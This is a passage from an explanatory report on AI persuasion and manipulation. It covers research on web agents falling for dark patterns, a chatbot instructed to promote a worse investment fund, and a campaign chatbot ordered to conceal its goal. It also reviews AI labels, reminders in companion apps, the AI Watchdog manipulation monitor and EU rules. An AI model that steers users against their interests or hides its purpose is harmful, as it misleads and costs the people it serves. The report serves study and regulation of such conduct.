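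| Dark pattern | Operator by itself | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the basket | Avoided it | 70% | 100% |
| Pre-ticked box | Stopped to ask | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | Stopped to ask | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Stopped to ask | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | Stopped to ask | 40% | 25% |
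| Disguised information | Stopped to ask | 20% | 33% |
| False urgency | Avoided it | 100% | 100% |

People and agents struggled with many of the same designs. People tended to skim the page or accept an unnecessary registration as normal, while agents took the shortest route to the goal. People were better at noticing that the result was wrong, and 70% of them removed the extra item.

Larger tests give very different figures for agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 600 generated tasks and 100 saved from real websites. *SusBench* (2025) inserted dark patterns into live sites and compared agents with 29 people. The figure for people in the first row below is an average across Tang and colleagues' 16 tasks.

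| Study | Dark patterns that agents fell for | Dark patterns that people fell for |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | None for Operator, 38% each for three general models | 28% |
| *DECEPTICON*, generated tasks | 60% to 79% | 31% |
| *DECEPTICON*, real websites | 55% to 71% | 33% |
| *SusBench* | 31.7% for the best agent | 32.5% |

People fell for about three in ten dark patterns in every study, while the results for agents depended heavily on the test. Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's attempts at each generated task to make its dark pattern harder to resist. This probably inflated the gap between agents and people, but it doesn't explain why agents fell for dark patterns so often on real websites. Cuvin and colleagues' agents also fell for fake popularity claims, which Tang and colleagues' agents all resisted, so resisting dark patterns on one page is a poor guide to resisting them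 on another.

More capable agents may not be safer. Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and models that reason for longer were more susceptible to dark patterns, although GPT-5 did somewhat better than GPT-4o in their main comparison. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that two of the agents that completed the most tasks were also the most susceptible. Agents that abandon a task partway can miss dark patterns that appear later, such as hidden fees. All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current products.

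### A person watching the agent

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the dark patterns when acting alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues say that supervision made people less likely to be caught in 14 tasks, but in four of those everybody avoided the pattern in both conditions. Supervision therefore helped in ten tasks and made people more likely to be caught in two. With about 11 people per task in each condition, one person's decision changes a task's avoidance rate by about 9 percentage points.

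Most of the remaining failures came when Operator handed the decision to its supervisor. Supervisors ended up safe 98% of the time in the 11 tasks where Operator avoided the pattern by itself, but only 54% of the time in the five where it stopped to ask. That was still better than the 33% they managed alone. A request for confirmation protects buyers only if they can see what is wrong, and those five patterns were the ones people found hardest to spot.

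Supervisors' attention also followed the agent's. When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, participants answered "no" 66% of the time after watching Operator, compared with 59% after working alone. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. As in a chat that offers one recommendation, people lost sight of the alternatives, although here no sponsor had paid for that.

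These results are limited because participants watched a recording. They could let the video continue or skip the task, but they couldn't take control. They were also paid to take part, whereas someone who delegates shopping to save time probably won't watch.

### What decides whether an assistant protects the buyer

An assistant can also protect a buyer who would be misled without it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether the same chatbot could mislead or protect investors. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value.

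Which fund was better depended on the amount invested, whatever the market did. Before any growth, investing 45 units leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 in fund A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 in fund B. Investing 100 leaves 89.2 in fund A and 91.2 in fund B. Participants earned real money based on the result.

Each chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini and had instructions to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

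| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant on commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. The chatbot therefore prevented many mistakes when its instructions favoured that fund, and caused slightly more when they favoured the worse one. The same model could identify the better fund, and did so in 99% of cases when the researchers asked it neutrally.

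Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice did not weaken the chatbot's influence. But they learned only that the bank's bonus depended on their decision, not which fund would earn it, so they had reason to be suspicious without knowing which way to adjust their choice.

An agent with no sponsor can still fail its user if its goal is too narrow. The general models in Tang and colleagues' study had nothing to gain from the extra item in the basket, but they treated reaching the checkout as success. Operator did better largely because its makers had told it to stop at sensitive steps. A buyer's protection therefore depends on whether the agent's instructions serve the buyer's interests and define an unwanted purchase or disclosure as a failure.

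Buyers can rarely see those instructions. ChatGPT users can now move in one click between an assistant that OpenAI says is independent and one that works for a seller. Researchers could ask both the same shopping question and count how often each mentions a cheaper rival.

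## Warnings, labels, reminders and monitoring tools

Like shoppers, users of companion apps and writing assistants can't see the instructions these systems follow. Some remedies tell people what they are dealing with, while others slow the conversation down or restrict what a company may build. Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety over the past two years, hundreds in total. Most rely on the easiest remedy, a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

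### Labelling a message as AI-generated

The argument for labels is that people trust machines less than human experts, so they will discount a message once they know that AI wrote it. Some early research suggested this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But a message can still change the views of people who rate it as unpersuasive.

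Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured how much a message changed people's opinions. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message by GPT-4o in favour of it, and rated their support again. The policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. The researchers told a random third of participants that an expert AI model had written it, another third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

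Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The message with the AI label raised support by 0.11 points more than the unlabelled one (interval from −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have reduced the effect by about a fifth at most. The message with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than the one with the human label (interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more).

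Of the people who saw an AI label, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. Most readers therefore learned something new from the label, but the message still persuaded them.

Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm views on, which made it easier to find an effect of labels because there was plenty of persuasion for a label to reduce. But the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which may carry the same weight whoever writes them down, and this made an effect harder to find. A label might matter more on a moving personal story, which is worth much less if nobody lived it. The label also called the AI an expert, which no law would require, and this may have offset some distrust. Older participants did respond about 3 points less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written,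 but age was one of five characteristics the researchers checked, and the result was only just statistically significant.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

A label on a chatbot gives people even less new information, because they usually know they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,500 British adults, run in the last week of July 2026. Each person had a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added, including the side it would take, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

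Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points when the instructions were shown.

A difference that is not significant may still be real, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. They decided beforehand that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and the test ruled out anything larger. Labelling probably made so little difference because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

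The effects of the fuller disclosure were largely what the theory of persuasion knowledge predicts. People who had seen the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were no angrier. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a reason to avoid such disclosures unless the law requires them.

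The reduction probably wouldn't be the same size in ordinary use. An order to conceal the goal is unusually incriminating, and a campaign that had to publish its instructions would delete that line. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the line, because the card disclosed everything at once. People may also stop reading such cards after seeing many of them. But participants had to chat for at least two rounds, while people at home could leave after reading the card, so the disclosure might protect some of them by leading them to avoid the conversation.

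The "halving" is also approximate. The experiment had no group that chatted about something unrelated, so part of each figure may be ordinary drift in people's ratings. If drift accounts for 2 points of each figure, the disclosure cut the real effect from 10.6 to 4.3, or by about 60%. Drift would not change the gap between the groups.

Other warnings have been less effective, including those about biased writing assistants and the "Sponsored" label in the e-book experiment. One explanation is that a useful warning shows people which way to correct their judgment. Investors who learned only that a bank had an interest in their choice did no better, while the campaign's card identified the side the chatbot would argue for. But the e-book label had little effect even though it marked exactly which books the assistant was promoting. Shoppers are used to advertising, so the word "Sponsored" may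 alarm them less than an order to hide something.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the European Union's regulation on political advertising, which requires disclosure of who sponsored an advertisement and, if personal data was used to target people, how. That regulation doesn't cover chatbots. A similar rule for chatbots would depend on companies truthfully describing the instructions they give their chatbots, so the researchers want disclosures that are legally binding and open to audit.

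### Reminders in companion apps

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. As enacted, it requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

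UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains why lawmakers wanted the reminders. Reports had linked ChatGPT and Character.AI to deaths by suicide, and lawmakers thought people would be less likely to become dependent on a chatbot if they were repeatedly reminded that it couldn't feel human emotion.

Some evidence supports this reasoning. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a friendly chatbot made people slightly more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, so beliefs about a chatbot can change with use. One respondent to a survey in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) described an attachment that had grown to a "borderline delusional level", with the characters seeming more real than intended. Reminders are meant to counter such beliefs. They are also cheap, and a regulator can check for them by opening the app.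 California's recurring reminders go only to minors, who may be less sure than adults of what a chatbot is.

In *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued against reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. They point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companions weren't human and became strongly attached anyway. Campos-Castillo says people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so can't judge them or gossip. Confiding in someone tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. The two are also concerned that these confidences lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer, according to WUWM, Milwaukee's public radio station.

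Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could hurt people who are already isolated, by telling them that the one thing that makes them feel supported isn't a person. Another respondent in *The Rise of AI Companions* said that when they felt low and wanted to chat with a bot, remembering that it was "entirely fictitious" made their loneliness worse. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

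Their article is an opinion paper, and the harm it describes is an inference, as is the benefit that lawmakers expect. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, in which any effect of an AI label on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot was no more than about 5 points out of 100 in either direction. But participants had only a single chat about policy and no existing attachment to the chatbot.

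The three-hour interval makes the question harder because reminders reach only people in very long sessions, whom lawmakers most want to protect and critics most fear hurting. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked for 5 to 10 minutes a day, so they would never have received one. Laestadius wants research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, for instance during an emotional conversation. A company that makes AI companions could test this by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders and measuring loneliness and dependence over several months, but no published trial seems to have done so.

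### A dog that barks at manipulation

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that reads a conversation as it happens and warns the user about manipulation. An animated dog sits beside the chat window. It sleeps when nobody is chatting, watches while the conversation goes on and barks when the tool suspects a dark pattern. The tool goes through the same steps after every reply:

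1. It sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, Llama 3.3, along with definitions of five dark patterns. These are hollow flattery, favouring one brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a subject the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful.
2. The model returns the name of the pattern it has found, if any.
3. If it has found one, the dog barks, and a panel names the suspected pattern and asks a question about that particular exchange to make the user reconsider it.
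4. The user closes the panel and carries on. In a stricter version, the chat stays blocked until the user types an answer.

The tool doesn't change the chatbot's reply or tell the user what to choose. The researchers kept it separate from the chatbot so that an outsider without the chatbot company's incentives could run it.

To test the tool, the researchers had 150 Americans use a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a week in Paris and prepare a presentation about social media. They scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 replies to contain a dark pattern. In one, the chatbot described a hotel warmly in two or three sentences and a nearby hotel in one flat sentence, although the second hotel was cheaper and had better Google ratings. After each scripted reply, participants accepted or declined the chatbot's suggestion or, as with the hotels, picked one of two options. They could also flag any message that seemed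 manipulative.

The table shows the results for the five groups of 30. Two groups got a briefing on the five patterns before they started, instead of warnings during the chat.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, and writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
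| Warning during the chat, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning during the chat, written answer required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly, by 18 percentage points. Judging by the spread of the scores, the 95% interval is about 8 to 28 points. The warning had a larger effect on the hotel choice. Half of the people without help picked the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the warning.

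Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the version requiring a written answer would work best, because making people commit to their own judgement had reduced overreliance on AI in some earlier research on one-off decisions. They suggest that writing the answer may have used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's reply. But the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly, and with 30 people per group the experiment could have missed fairly large differences. The briefings may also have worked, since both reduced compliance by about 12 points and narrowly missed significance.

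The tool didn't help people recognise manipulation, the main outcome the researchers had planned to improve. Four in five participants flagged nothing. People who got the dismissable warning resisted the steering, but they were no more likely than the others to say afterwards that the chatbot had used dark patterns.

False alarms may explain part of this. The researchers report that in the group with the dismissable warning, the tool missed 1.3 of the 10 scripted replies on average and raised an alert on 4.1 others. The dog barked about 13 times in 28 replies, nearly a third of them while the chatbot was following a neutral script. People who hear a bark after almost half the replies might become wary of everything the chatbot suggests. The measure of compliance covers only the steered decisions, so it doesn't show whether people saw through a bad suggestion or had started rejecting suggestions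 in general.

Following a steered suggestion also wasn't always a mistake. Someone who accepted an itinerary idea after some flattery may still have got a good idea. The hotel choice is the most convincing example of a mistake because one option was worse on both price and ratings, but participants didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay there.

A company could turn this kind of tool against its users, because a program that reframes every reply as people read it can itself persuade them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent audits of monitors as well as chatbots. The tool must also read every message, and in a survey they cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue that the monitor should run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran its model on the researchers' server.

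### Pauses, shorter replies and easy exits

Other proposals would change the pace or length of a conversation without telling the user anything. The best evidence for changing the pace comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' test of a slowed-down AI, and the best evidence on leaving a conversation comes from the Harvard team's farewell experiment. Neither study shows that users end up better off.

| Limit | What experiments found | What is still inferred |
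|---|---|---|
| Shorter, slower replies | 4.2 points less persuasion in typed debates about policy | That people would make better decisions |
| A written answer before the chat continues | No clear advantage over a warning the user can dismiss | That more effort leads to more careful thought |
| A plain goodbye | People leave about 30 to 80 seconds sooner than after a manipulative one | That leaving sooner prevents dependence |
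| Break reminders or daily time limits | Little direct evidence, since the long trials did not limit how much people could chat | That people who chat less will be less lonely |

Limits on length and speed weaken good arguments as much as bad ones. For example, the brief version of the vaccine chatbot seemed to persuade parents less than the longer one, and few health officials would want that. A 90-second wait, like the one in the debating experiments, would be intolerable in a tool for fixing spreadsheets, so such limits make sense only where a system is trying to change someone's mind. Applying them would require identifying those conversations, which AI Watchdog's model does imperfectly.

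Letting users leave easily has fewer drawbacks. A user who has said goodbye loses little if the app says goodbye back, and a plea to stay has no obvious legitimate purpose. It is unknown whether an easy exit would make people less dependent, because the experiment covered only a single session.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation and requires some disclosure. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI, and its ban on manipulative techniques has applied since 2 February 2025, according to a timeline published by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The law firm Reed Smith dates the formal start of enforcement to August 2026 in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

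The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots or voice assistants must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Systems that generate text, sound or images must also mark their output in a form that software can detect. An amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce them, according to *EU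 AI Act Update* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

In typed chat, a duty to disclose AI will often be unnecessary, because nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI without being told. Disclosure should matter more on the telephone, where a good synthetic voice can pass for a person. Even then, knowing may not make the AI less persuasive. They cite research by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI system changed people's beliefs about as much when they thought they were talking to a human. The duty is therefore easier to defend on grounds of honesty than as protection against influence.

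The ban is aimed more directly at influence, but it applies only under several conditions, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarises. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. This means that they make people noticeably less able to choose on an informed basis, and so lead them to a choice they would not have made without the influence. The distortion must also be reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm.

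### Why an interface effect is hard to prove

The ban is easier to apply to deception than to a chatbot's style of presentation. According to the law firm Freshfields, one of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative. A regulator can establish that the listener was misled about who was speaking. A warm tone, a pretty face or a 300-word reply contains no false statement, and many harmless products have all three.

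It is also unclear how the ban treats unplanned manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers harmful effects the company did not intend, but Freshfields reports that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside it in some conditions. It is therefore uncertain whether the ban covers an AI companion's plea for a user not to leave, since outsiders can't tell from the words alone whether the company wanted them.

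The hardest condition to prove may be that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. An experiment can show this for a group but not for any particular person. In the e-book study, roughly two in five of the people who chose a sponsored book after a sales pitch would probably have picked one anyway, judging by the group that got no pitch, but nobody can tell from a transcript which ones. The Act covers groups as well as individuals, so group evidence may be enough. But gathering it requires building and running two versions of a product that differ in one feature, which usually only the company can do.

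In experiments, the effects of interfaces are mostly small for each person, such as a minute or so of extra chatting, a cheap book or a few points more sadness at the end of the week. These effects could add up over a year of daily use, but the trials haven't lasted long enough to show it. The Commission also seems to regard engaging design as acceptable in itself. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companions designed to increase engagement without manipulative or deceptive practices among its examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm. The friendliest chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial would probably fall into that category, even though a friendly manner made people more attached.

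### What each measure acts on

The measures differ in whether they change what the user knows, how long the user has to think or what the provider does.

| Acts on | Measures | Best experimental evidence | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's knowledge | AI labels, reminders, disclosure of purpose | AI labels made no measurable difference, while showing a chatbot's instructions cut the change in opinion by 6.8 points | The user, in every conversation |
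| The user's time to think | Shorter and slower replies, pauses | Slowing and shortening an AI's replies cut its effect by 4.2 points | The provider once, though every user waits |
| The provider's conduct | Bans, limits on what instructions may say | An assistant told to push sponsored books steered 34 percentage points more people to them than one that only listed them first | The provider, with a regulator checking |

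AI Watchdog doesn't fit neatly into any row. It was designed to improve users' knowledge, but it changed their behaviour without making them more aware of manipulation, so it may have worked mainly by interrupting them.

The last row compares two sets of instructions to the same models, so it only estimates what a rule against the persuasive instructions might achieve if companies obeyed it. Labelling the sponsored books had a much smaller effect, if any. This suggests that changing the assistant works better than warning the user, at least in shopping, where a regulator can define the forbidden instruction fairly easily. Political persuasion is harder to regulate, because an instruction to argue for a policy is legitimate and a ban would also stop campaigns from using chatbots honestly.

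Disclosure could inform users and also help regulators enforce the other measures. A company that had to publish or file its assistant's instructions would have to drop a line such as "conceal your goal" or leave a record of it. That record would give regulators evidence of purpose, which transcripts alone don't provide. But a company can train a model to steer people without writing any instruction down, so regulators would also need to see how it trained the model and which versions it tested on its users.
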